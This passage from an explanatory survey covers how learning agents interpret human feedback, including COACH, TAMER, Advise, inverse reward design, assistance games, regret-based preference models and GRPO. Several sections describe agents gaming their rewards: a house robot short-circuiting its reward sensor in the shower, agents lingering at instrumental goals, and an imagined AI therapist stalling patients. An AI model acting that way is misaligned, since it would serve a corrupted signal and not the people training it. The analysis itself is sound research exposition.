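$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them in the opposite direction. In the junction example, the three actions start equally likely, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, and each signal affects only the latest action. The two presses for the side passage raise its probability from 33 to 58 percent and lower the corridor's to 21 percent. The three signals for the corridor raise its probability to 48, then 58, then 66 percent. Each press raises the probability of the action it follows, including the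 single presses that lowered TAMER's estimate, and silence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This rule also improves the robot's performance on the task if the feedback equals the advantage. The standard formula for how expected return $\rho$ changes with the parameters, known as the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a).$$

The weight $d(s)$ is larger for situations that the robot visits more often, with later visits counting for less. The robot takes each action with probability $\pi(s,a)$, which cancels the $\pi(s,a)$ that COACH divides by, so COACH's average update in a given situation is $\alpha \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, f$. If the trainer reports $Q^\pi$, this matches the formula. If the trainer reports the advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, the only new term is $V^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$, which is zero because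 the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out.

The robot tosses a coin to choose between a corridor worth 8.1 and a side passage worth 6.56. With a step size of 1, if the trainer reports the value of each choice, the robot's preference for the corridor changes by +4.05 after it picks the corridor and by −3.28 after it picks the side passage, which averages +0.385. If the trainer reports the advantage instead, +0.77 for the corridor and −0.77 for the side passage, the preference changes by +0.385 every time. The robot learns the same thing on average from both kinds of feedback, but with much less noise from advantages.

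Trainers' signals arrive about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so COACH applies each one to an action slightly in the past. It can also spread the signal over earlier actions using an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the robot has recently done.

COACH and Advise give the same result for the original record but can give different results for others. Suppose the trainer praises the side passage three times as the robot learns to take it, and then praises the corridor twice. Between these two routes, Advise compares three instances of praise with two and favors the side passage by 90 percent to 10. COACH slightly favors the corridor, at 55 percent, because praise for an unlikely action changes the policy more than praise for a likely one. If the trainer then criticizes the side passage once, Advise rates the two routes equally, while COACH raises the corridor to 68 percent.

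A trainer who grades on improvement would give feedback in this order, and COACH handles such feedback better. But if the last few signals are careless mistakes, COACH adjusts to the mistakes too readily, and counting every signal equally is safer.

### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on an 8-by-5 grid, where the agent had to go around a row of forbidden squares to reach its goal. They paired each algorithm with three simulated trainers and ran each pairing 99 times. The first trainer rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal and penalized it for entering forbidden squares. The second also praised each correct action. The third gave the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

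| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and penalties only | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, unless signals also affected earlier actions |
| Correct actions | Went around in cycles | Best | Almost as good as TAMER |
| Advantage | Struggled; 14% still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% never improved | Best |

Each learner did best with the kind of feedback its designers assumed, so the experiment can't show which reading of feedback is right. The right reading depends on how people give feedback, and in the dog experiments they rewarded both improvement and correctness. COACH is the safest of the three learners for such a trainer, because it did well with both kinds of feedback. The simulated trainer also knew the learner's policy perfectly, which no person does.

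### Five behaviors on a robot

COACH's main physical test used the same TurtleBot, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, +4 or −1, and taught it five behaviors:

- approaching a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing away from a nearby ball and turning away from a distant one;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
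- driving to the cylinder.

Each took less than two minutes. For the back-and-forth behavior, the trainer separately taught the robot to approach each object and turn away once it was close. When the robot saw both objects, it combined the two behaviors. For the last behavior, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball as a lure to lead it to the cylinder. A +4 strengthened the whole sequence of movements, after which the robot could drive to the cylinder without the ball.

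TAMER learned the first three behaviors but not the last two. It kept forgetting what it had learned about one object while learning about the other, and it had no way to strengthen a long sequence of past actions.

The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately tapered praise and adjusted its strength. Hand-built image features also made it easy for the robot to pick out the ball and cylinder. The demonstration shows that an expert can train a robot this way very quickly, but not how well other people would do.

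### When COACH converges

A trainer may not report the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* examines COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of each step, a 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. It concludes that COACH should work with the advantage but can settle on worse behavior with the other two, because the algorithm ignores the discount factor.

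For example, suppose an agent can get 10 points now, or 4 points now and 10 on the next step. If rewards on the next step count half as much, the first option is worth 10 and the second only 9. COACH counts both rewards in full, so it values the second option at 14 and chooses it. This is a fairly mild fault in a robot whose trainer mainly wants it to finish the job.

The paper proposes episodic COACH (E-COACH) as a replacement. It gives less weight to later updates in an episode, according to the discount factor, and credits each signal to every earlier action in the episode without reducing the credit for older ones. The paper proves that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback.

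The proofs assume that the trainer is perfectly consistent and follows one of the three schemes exactly. For the scheme with 1s and 0s, they also assume that the trainer has one fixed action in mind for each situation. Even then, the algorithm may converge to a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one.

The proof for 1s and 0s also adds up the feedback over an endless run. On average, E-COACH makes the same updates as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, with feedback as the reward. It is therefore as vulnerable to positive reward cycles as Q-learning. In the corridor with the dock two steps away, the correct route earns 1.9 if the praise stops on arrival, while going back and forth forever earns 5.26. If the trainer keeps praising the robot for staying at the dock, the correct behavior earns 10 and the theorem holds. It does not hold if the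 trainer praises each correct step but stops once the robot has docked.

This may explain why the two papers report different results for Q-learning. The agent moved in cycles when MacGlashan and colleagues praised correct actions, but it did well with the same kind of feedback in the 2021 experiments, which used a ten-by-ten grid. The two papers may have treated arrival at the goal differently.

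COACH behaves more like a reward maximizer the further back it applies each feedback signal. Short traces prevent cycles but also stop it from learning from delayed feedback, the same trade-off as in TAMER. Only true advantage feedback avoids this trade-off, because an agent's advantages under its own policy average zero in every situation. The agent therefore has no net future praise to collect, and long traces do no harm.

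### Learning from raw images

Deep versions of these algorithms replace tables and hand-built features with neural networks. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained an agent to complete tasks in the video game Minecraft from the game's pixels, using 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback per task. Training could be this short because the network first learned to compress game images without feedback, so the trainer didn't have to teach it to process them, and because the agent stored the behavior that led up to each feedback signal and learned from it repeatedly.

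Learning repeatedly from old praise doesn't fit well with the idea behind COACH, that trainers judge an action against the agent's habits at the time. Arumugam and colleagues correct for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but not for changes in the habits the trainer judged it against. If someone praised the side passage when the robot usually backed up, that praise still counts in the side passage's favor after the robot has learned to take the corridor, when the same trainer might criticize taking the side passage.

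Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues, uses a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback, and it learned to play an arcade game. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a network to estimate whether an action was right when the labels may be wrong. In simulations, their method performed as well as or better than the alternatives on average.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

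Some recent systems still learn from people's live reactions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise to learn from many trainers. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, that uses a trainer's continuous scores directly as reward. GUIDE also learns to predict these scores so that training can continue after the person leaves. It performed better than earlier approaches on difficult visual tasks, so treating feedback as reward, the oldest way of interpreting it, can still work well when scores arrive constantly. But trainers' standards change, and *Pref-GUIDE* corrects for this by turning scores given close together in time into comparisons.

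Many of the leading robot systems rely less on praise. They use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end of each attempt. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model to assess the robot's progress and generate its rewards. On four real tasks, success rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent within 200 attempts, and human help sped up learning further.

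These systems still use the advantage, but a program usually calculates it. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) introduced RECAP, a method that trains a network to estimate how well the robot is likely to do from each point in a task. RECAP uses these estimates to label each action's advantage as positive or negative, then trains the robot's model to produce actions that match a given label. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots in shops. When the robot is at work, the label is always positive, which steers it toward the better behavior in its training data. *ALIGN* (2026) instead predicts the label without first calculating a score.

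People mostly contribute to this training by demonstrating tasks and taking over when the robot goes wrong. The shop robots' system judges the robot's own actions against expected results, but always counts human corrections as positive, whatever advantage the network estimates. That is risky if the person is clumsy. *BEE* (2026) addresses this by learning which parts of people's corrections are consistent. If people always move a gripper to the same height but vary its angle, the robot has to stay close to that height but can find a better angle for itself. *BEE* achieved an average success rate of 91.2 percent, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two rival methods.

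### The learner's policy and the learner's goals

Of the four algorithms at the junction, only COACH allows the same action to deserve praise when the agent is performing poorly and criticism when it is performing well. TAMER can follow a trainer whose standards change by giving recent signals more weight, but it doesn't connect the change to its own behavior. If the same action gets an early "right" and a later "wrong", Advise treats one of them as a mistake.

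None of the four algorithms changes its interpretation of praise according to what the robot is trying to do. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel to the far end of the building, and a person says "good" when it steps toward the dock. With Advise, the robot can also learn from its own reward for making the delivery. If its experience makes the far end 95 percent likely to be the right way, and the label makes the dock 90 percent likely, it heads for the far end with a probability of 68 percent. A second "good" raises the probability that it heads for the dock to 81 percent. The robot's goal can outweigh the praise at first, but Advise doesn't account for the possibility that the person doesn't know about the parcel.

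In recent robot systems, the label given to an action depends on the robot's current goal. The shop robots' labels come from a network that estimates success under a particular instruction, so picking up a box can have a positive advantage when the instruction is to restock a shelf and a negative one when it is to clear the aisle. However, a person chooses that goal, and a program rather than a person makes the judgment.

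## Inferring what a person wants from their feedback

Q-learning, TAMER, Advise and COACH all use feedback to improve actions without inferring why the person gave it. Value learning means designing an AI system to infer what people want instead of giving it a finished objective. Such a system treats praise and criticism as evidence of the person's goal and plans how to achieve it. But it needs a model of the person to infer the goal from feedback, and if that model is wrong, it can infer the wrong goal however much feedback it receives.

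### Feedback as a choice among alternatives

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with one model. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, each option stands for something the robot could do, and better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

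Here $r$ is the reward function the person has in mind, which the robot can't see, and $\psi(c)$ is the robot behavior that option $c$ stands for. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and at $\beta = 0$ they choose at random.

When someone compares two routes, those routes are the options, but in other cases the robot has to work out what the person could have done instead. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so they must have preferred it to stay where it was, and the robot can use this to avoid the same mistake in future. Even a neat row of shoes by a door is evidence of what someone wants, because someone took the trouble to line them up.

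For praise, Jeon and colleagues rely on findings that people judge a robot against their expectations. "Good" stands for what the robot did, and "bad" stands for what the person expected it to do. Suppose a robot can reach its charging dock by three routes, and it considers two goals the person might have:

| Route | Worth if the person wants it charged soon | Worth if the person wants it out of people's way |
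|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 0 |
| Side passage | 2 | 2 |
| Loop around the building | 0 | 3 |

The robot thinks both goals equally likely. It takes the side passage, and the person says "good." If the person expected it to take the corridor, and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of hearing "good" are

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{soon}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3} = 0.27, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \text{out of the way}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = 0.88.$$

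By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants the robot out of the way rises from 50 percent to $0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27)$, or 77 percent. The loop is now worth $0.77 \times 3 = 2.3$ on average, while the side passage is still worth 2, so the robot takes the loop on its next trip. A robot that took "good" to mean the action was right would have kept using the side passage.

If the person expected the loop instead, the two probabilities swap. The robot becomes 77 percent sure that the person wants it charged soon, and next time it takes the corridor. The same word about the same action leads the robot to opposite conclusions. The robot may be able to use its own habits to guess what the person expected, since people who train virtual dogs seem to judge them partly by how they usually behave. But a visitor who has never seen the robot will have other expectations.

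A robot can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If someone hits the off switch when they could have offered a gentle correction, the robot was probably doing something quite bad. These inferences depend on correctly identifying the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

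### A written reward as evidence

An agent can also treat a hand-written reward function as feedback. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives into it.

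Their robot assumes instead that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the places she had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ is the reward she wrote, $w^*$ the one she really wants and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{true reward, under } w^*, \text{ of the behavior that } \tilde{w} \text{ produces in } \tilde{M}]\big).$$

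On a map without lava, a reward function that penalizes lava produces the same behavior as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from what Alice wrote.

The robot also has to act sensibly under that uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to crossing a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one square saves 2 points. The average for lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. The robot in the experiments planned for the worst case, in which the shortcut is worth $-10 + 2 = -8$, so it went around the lava.

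In simple simulated worlds, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava. It also helped when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. All the methods did much worse when the robot first sorted each square into a familiar type of terrain, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should ask the designer follow-up questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops this idea with a system that proposes new environments to the designer and treats each reward function as evidence only about the environment it was written for.

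Praise needs the same care, because "good" said in an empty corridor is weak evidence of what the person would want in a crowded one. The method also fails if the right goal isn't among the candidates, as with the delivery robot whose turns were supposed to match. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* lists this as an unsolved problem, because an agent has to notice when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach.

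### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the person writes a reward function and the robot interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the two as partners in a game. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The robot tries only to achieve the person's goal, without adopting the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should try to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

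Hearing "good" adds nothing to the robot's reward in such a game, so praise is useful only if it leads the robot to do something better. Switching from the side passage to the loop raised the robot's expected reward from 2 to 2.3, so the word was worth about 0.3 on each later trip. If the robot had already been sure of the person's goal, the word would have been worth nothing. This is a form of goal-dependent valuation, but the goal is the person's, and the value of praise also depends on what the robot already knows.

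The person has a reason to teach the robot what they want. In one example, someone wants office supplies and values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would then know that the person prefers paperclips, but not how strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

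Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) likewise emphasizes that people in these games have an incentive to act informatively. But the robot has to expect them to do this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot infers from an action depends on what it thinks the person might have done under other goals. If it believed that people always make one of each out of habit, it would learn nothing from seeing someone do so.

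For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a larger one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ houses. The assistant plans by predicting the person's next actions and the rewards. In tests with a simulated person, it placed or removed enough blocks to build 27 percent of the house. With its help, the simulated person finished more of the house and needed 158 building actions instead of 200. A standard reinforcement learner gave almost no help, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to do nothing.

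The assistant also saved real players a significant number of actions, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. If it had taken the correction as a comment on one action, it would have applied it only to that block.

Serving several people at once is harder. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that people with different goals may act strategically to mislead the robot. Someone who mildly prefers staples could pretend to hate paperclips to sway a joint decision toward staples.

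### When the signal is wrong

Feedback can also be wrong because of a fault in how it reaches the robot. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the reward the robot observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum.

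A robot that maximizes observed reward will stay in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot can do just as badly if it uses observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Suppose the robot can always reach ten places, at most two of them give false readings, and it has no way to find out which. It will settle on the place whose reading usually goes with high reward. If that reading is false, the robot can average 0.1 reward per step when 1 was possible.

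This limits de Font-Reaulx's argument that an agent has no reason to manufacture a signal it treats as evidence. The argument works for a robot that knows it is playing a recording of "good," but not for one that can't tell the recording from a person.

The paper's remedy is to let the robot learn about a place without being there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns how good the shower is only while standing in it, where the sensor is broken. If people can also comment on the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, it can compare reports received in different places. When at most $q$ places distort what the robot hears, a majority of reports from more than $2q$ places must be right. If one place is faulty, reports from three places are enough. Demonstrations, stories and careful evaluations of past behavior can all provide such reports, whereas an immediate "good" usually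 concerns what the robot is doing at the time.

Comparing reports doesn't help if the person is mistaken, because someone with a false belief about showers will repeat the mistake in every room. It also doesn't help if the robot misunderstands how people form their judgments.

### Total reward and regret

Many systems learn a reward function by asking people which of two short pieces of behavior, called segments, they prefer. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward in each segment:

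$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} r - \sum_{B} r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A rival model assumes that people compare regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are values under the best possible policy, then

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{(s,a) \in A} \big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big], \qquad P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

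Each term is the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against the best policy and not, as in COACH, against the learner's current one.

Suppose a robot is at a junction three steps from its dock, with a reward of 10 for docking and a discount factor of 0.9. A person compares two segments, one in which the robot steps toward the dock and one in which it steps back. Neither step earns a reward, so the total-reward model predicts that people choose at random. The step forward has a regret of 0 and the step back a regret of $8.1 - 0.9 \times 7.29 = 1.54$, so the regret model predicts that people choose the step forward 82 percent of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

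The regret model's predictions can also seem odd. Suppose one robot takes the last step into the dock and another takes a correct step from the junction. Neither has made a mistake, so the model predicts that people will choose each segment equally often, but many people would probably prefer the one in which the robot docks.

Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, proposed the regret model with several colleagues in 2022. In their study, people compared segments of a simulated delivery task, and regret predicted their preferences better than total reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to better behavior.

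If people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it learns each action's optimal advantage instead of its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 2024 study of this mistake by Knox and colleagues. They found that it is harmless in theory if the learned advantages are exact, because the best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less. In practice the estimates are approximate, and agents that maximized them did poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end.

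For example, if every learned score in the corridor is 1.2 too high, the algorithm still correctly predicts every comparison between segments of equal length, because the error cancels out. But each correct step now earns 1.2, so going to the dock returns $1.2 + 1.08 + 0.97 = 3.25$. Standing still at the junction has a regret of 0.81, so it earns 0.39 per step, or 3.9 if the robot stands there forever. Since this is more than 3.25, the robot never docks.

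### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund and colleagues study a related confusion between terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which are a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables (a terminal goal), or she may dislike them and eat them for her health (an instrumental goal). An assistant that knows her reason can cook more vegetables in the first case or look for a healthier ice cream in the second. If it wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables, it will serve her more food she dislikes.

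Their main example has three situations and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| Situation | True reward per step | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Goes on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state, whichever action it picks |

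Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then receives a reward of −1 and then one of 100. A full round averages 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal comes next. Measured from the common state, the values of the three situations are 0, 97.1 and 99.0. Suppose the learned reward $\hat{r}$ mixes in a small share $\lambda$ of value:

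$$\hat{r} = (1 - \lambda)\, r + \lambda V^*$$

With $\lambda = 0.03$, the instrumental goal scores $0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 97.1 = 1.94$. An agent that stays there collects 1.94 on every step, while an agent that keeps moving collects only about 1.00 per step on average. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. In this example, any share $\lambda$ above about 2 percent is enough to make it stay. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that this happens however small the share is, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

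Ordinary reward learning can produce far more than 2 percent confusion between reward and value. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a segment by the reward in it plus the value of where it ends. For segments of equal length that start in the same place, this is the same as comparing regret. If each segment is a single step, people choose according to $V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_1')$, where $s_1$ and $s_1'$ are where the two steps lead. An algorithm that assumes people compare total reward, and that scores each situation, models the same choices as $\hat{r}(s_1) - \hat{r}(s_1')$. With enough data, its learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete confusion. If it had scored actions instead of situations, it would have learned something like the advantage.

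Potential-based shaping can use value to guide an agent without changing the best policy. It treats value as a potential, which the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. An agent that treats value as reward instead collects it again on every step it stays in that state.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems whenever an agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can linger at a step toward it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder toward a key and then stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from transcripts of treatment for compulsive handwashing. Getting a patient to resist washing for one minute is a good early step, so it scores well. A cured patient leaves and the therapist gets no more reward, so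 it keeps asking for one minute and never builds up to ten.

These cases are suggestive, but the theorem covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. A designer who noticed the therapist's behavior could correct it, though another instrumental goal might then take its place.

### Feedback in words

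A person who can speak in sentences can prevent some of these confusions by saying, for example, "I only eat these for my health." In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how people give feedback in sentences. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game. The learner steered a robot to collect colored shapes, and the teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages between rounds.

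Teachers evaluated what the learner had done ("good job") in 63 percent of rounds and described what was valuable ("pink squares are good") in 34 percent. They said what the learner should have done in only 6 percent. They tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. By the time a learner hears mostly praise, it may already know most of what the teacher wants.

Sumers and colleagues then built learners that infer the value of each kind of shape from the messages. After "good job," the learner raises its estimates for the shapes it has just collected. If it collected two pink squares and a yellow circle, it needs other rounds to determine which of them pleased the teacher. After "pink squares are good," it raises only the estimate for pink squares.

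A "literal" learner used only the sentiment in the words. A "pragmatic" learner also made two assumptions about how people talk. It took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as approval, and it lowered its estimates for whatever the teacher didn't mention. A third learner was a small neural network trained on the earlier games. In live games with 148 new teachers, they achieved the following average scores, as a percentage of the best possible:

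| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

With two rough assumptions about teachers, the learner came close to human performance, though the human learners also had the advantage of seeing their scores. In a separate test on messages drawn from many teachers, the pragmatic learner learned from evaluations such as praise, scoring 50.4 when it saw nothing else, but it scored higher, 58.2, when it saw only descriptions.

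The assumption that unmentioned things don't matter suits a game in which teachers have a few shapes to describe, but it could mislead a household robot. Someone who says "thanks for doing the dishes" doesn't usually mean that the laundry is unimportant.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give a general account of how much language feedback can help an agent that never sees a reward. The agent considers hypotheses, such as "this user likes fantasy films," and rules out those that conflict with the feedback. The researchers assume that the agent can work out which rewards each hypothesis implies and check a hypothesis against a piece of feedback, and that on average no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one.

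Consider a lock with four dials of ten digits each. The number of attempts needed depends on what a helper says after each one:

| Feedback | Attempts needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole combination is right | Up to 10,000 |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | Up to 40 |
| The correct digit for the first wrong dial | About 4 |
| The whole combination | 1 |

Xu and colleagues likewise prove that, for problems with a hidden sequence of steps, learning from a bare "right" or "wrong" can take exponentially longer than learning from an explanation. They also prove that their measure of difficulty is no higher for language feedback than for reward, as long as the language feedback lets the agent distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards. Their algorithm, HELiX, takes an action if it is best under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise tries the most promising action.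 With a language model generating the hypotheses, HELiX did better at *Battleship* and *Minesweeper* than the same model reasoning once before each move.

A kind trainer can violate the third assumption by saying "great work" whatever the robot does. The hypothesis that the robot is already doing everything right will then fit the feedback better than the true hypothesis.

### Whether feedback can identify a goal

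All these methods assume something about how people's feedback relates to their goals. Critics object that the feedback alone can't show whether the assumption is true. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, a person's choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and $r$, and

$$\beta \times r = (-\beta) \times (-r).$$

A person who reliably praises what they want gives exactly the same feedback as a person who wants the opposite and reliably praises what they don't want. An agent therefore can't tell which of the two it is learning from, however much feedback it receives.

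Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for corrupted rewards. If the true reward of a place is $R(s)$, between 0 and 1, the rewards the robot observes always fit a second explanation, in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and the signal is distorted to match. Over 100 steps, a robot that earns 90 under one explanation earns 10 under the other. If the robot has to allow for every possible distortion, no behavior can cut its worst-case loss by more than half. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong accounts of a person's goals and reasoning are about as simple as the right one.

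This problem is more fundamental than the one in the example of Alice and the lava. Many reward functions fit Alice's tests even if she never makes a mistake, but adding a test with lava would distinguish between them. No additional test can distinguish a sensible person from a perfectly perverse one with the opposite goal.

The usual solution is to assume that people are roughly rational. Jeon and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. This rules out the perverse explanation, and people seem to make a similar assumption about one another all the time. The assumption helps less when people make ordinary, systematic mistakes. A robot that assumed the trainers in the garden experiment were roughly rational could conclude that many of them wanted it to pace up and down the path.

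Researchers can also learn how people give feedback by studying cases where the goal is already known. Sumers and colleagues assigned each teacher a reward function, so their neural network could learn how messages relate to rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best models of the human player combined planning with imitation. Learning from known goals replaces an assumption about rationality with the assumption that people talk and act in ordinary life as they do in the experiment. Researchers can at least partly test the second assumption.

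A robot may not need to identify the goal exactly, as long as it ranks policies correctly. Where the possible goals disagree, it can ask the person or choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. For example, a robot that is unsure whether it should avoid lava can go around it. This approach fails when the possible goals are exact opposites, because whatever helps under one does equal harm under the other. A robot that gave the two equal weight would have no reason to prefer any action, so its designers have to build in the assumption that people usually praise what they want.

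## How language models trained on feedback interpret it

A language model in training usually doesn't read its feedback, whereas the robot in the corridor has to hear "good" before it can use it. The model writes an answer, a separate program scores the answer, and a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the score for a programming task is often 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. For tasks without tests, the score may come from a preference model, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers.

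Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem, and two of them pass. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each program's score with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes the passing programs more likely and the others less likely. If the model improves and six of the eight pass, each pass gets +0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't change the model. A pass therefore counts for less as the model gets better, much as people praise a virtual dog less for a trick it has mastered.

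The four readings of "good" apply to what the model does after training, when it reads about a grader or infers that it is facing one. They don't apply during training, because the model isn't interpreting anything then.

When a user praises a language model in a conversation, for example by typing "great, thanks," the words become part of the text that the model reads before its next reply. They may change that reply, but they don't change the model's weights. Their influence ends with the conversation unless the model keeps notes or its developer later trains on the transcript.

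### Whether reward becomes the aim

In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many people wrongly expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that want reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to that action, and those processes were about trash and cans. The robot gets better at putting trash away. If it later discovers the button, it will decide whether to press it based on the concerns it already has, which don't include button presses.

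Turner argued that training selects for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for agents that seek reward itself. He was answering the objection that selecting agents for high reward should eventually produce agents that seek it. If the only red object in a room is the goal, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but few people organize their lives around that aim.

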